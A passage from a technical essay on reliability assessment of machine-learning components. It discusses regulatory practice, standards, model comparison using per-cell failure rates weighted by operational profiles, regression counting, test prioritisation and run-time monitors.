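Regulators already use probabilistic evidence for conventional systems. According to Dong and colleagues, testing with an operational profile is established practice for conventional software, and industry standards support it. UK nuclear regulation requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires new medical devices to be substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

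These principles can set a target for a system with a learned component, but they don't include a method for showing that the component meets it. When Dong and colleagues wrote, existing safety standards could not be applied to such systems, and there was no generally accepted way to certify them.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard, covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. These methods can prove that a cell contains no violations or can bound its failure rate. They do not determine the cell's share of use, so a robustness result that follows the standard is only part of the evidence for a reliability claim.

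In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. This helps set the limits of the input region. To calculate a failure probability, an analyst also needs to know how often each set of conditions occurs within those limits.

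### Uses that need less than a full profile

Some decisions require only rough knowledge of the profile. Marzari and colleagues propose using violation rates to choose the safest of several models, but a rate that weights all inputs equally can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose model A has the failure rates from the two-cell example, and model B fails at a rate of 0.001 in both cells. Model B has the lower equal-weight rate (0.001 compared with 0.005), but model A fails about one-ninth as often when the rare cell receives 1% of use. Model A is the better choice as long as that cell receives less than about 9.9% of use. Engineers may be confident that the share is below this threshold even if they can't say whether it is 1% or 3%.

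If one model has a lower failure rate in every cell, it is the better choice however use is divided among the cells, provided that the inputs within each cell follow the distribution used to measure the rates.

To compare a new version of a model with the old one, an analyst can count the inputs on which only the new version violates the specification:

#[the old version meets the specification and the new version violates it]

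If an exact count finds no new violations, the new version is at least as reliable as the old one under every operational profile within the region. Otherwise, the increase in failure probability is at most M times the share of inputs with new violations. Comparing only total violation rates could hide a serious problem, because an update might remove 1,000 violations that never occur in use and add one that occurs every day.

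Measurements by cell can also show where to test next. Cells that are common in use but contain no labelled data are obvious candidates. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that testers who ignore the operational profile may waste effort on failures that users rarely or never encounter. But testing only the most common inputs would miss the rare cell in the example, which causes most of the failures. A better method is to rank cells by their share of use multiplied by the highest failure rate that the evidence allows. If the analyst knows only that the failure rate is below 0.1% in the common cell and below 20% in the rare one, the rare cell could contribute twice as much to the failure probability, so it ranks first.

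Run-time blocking depends least on the profile. A monitor that accepts outputs only in regions proved safe lets no violations through, however often each input occurs. The profile does determine how often the backup controller takes over. Engineers still have to show that the backup is safe when it takes over, and a change in the profile could make this happen much more often than they planned.
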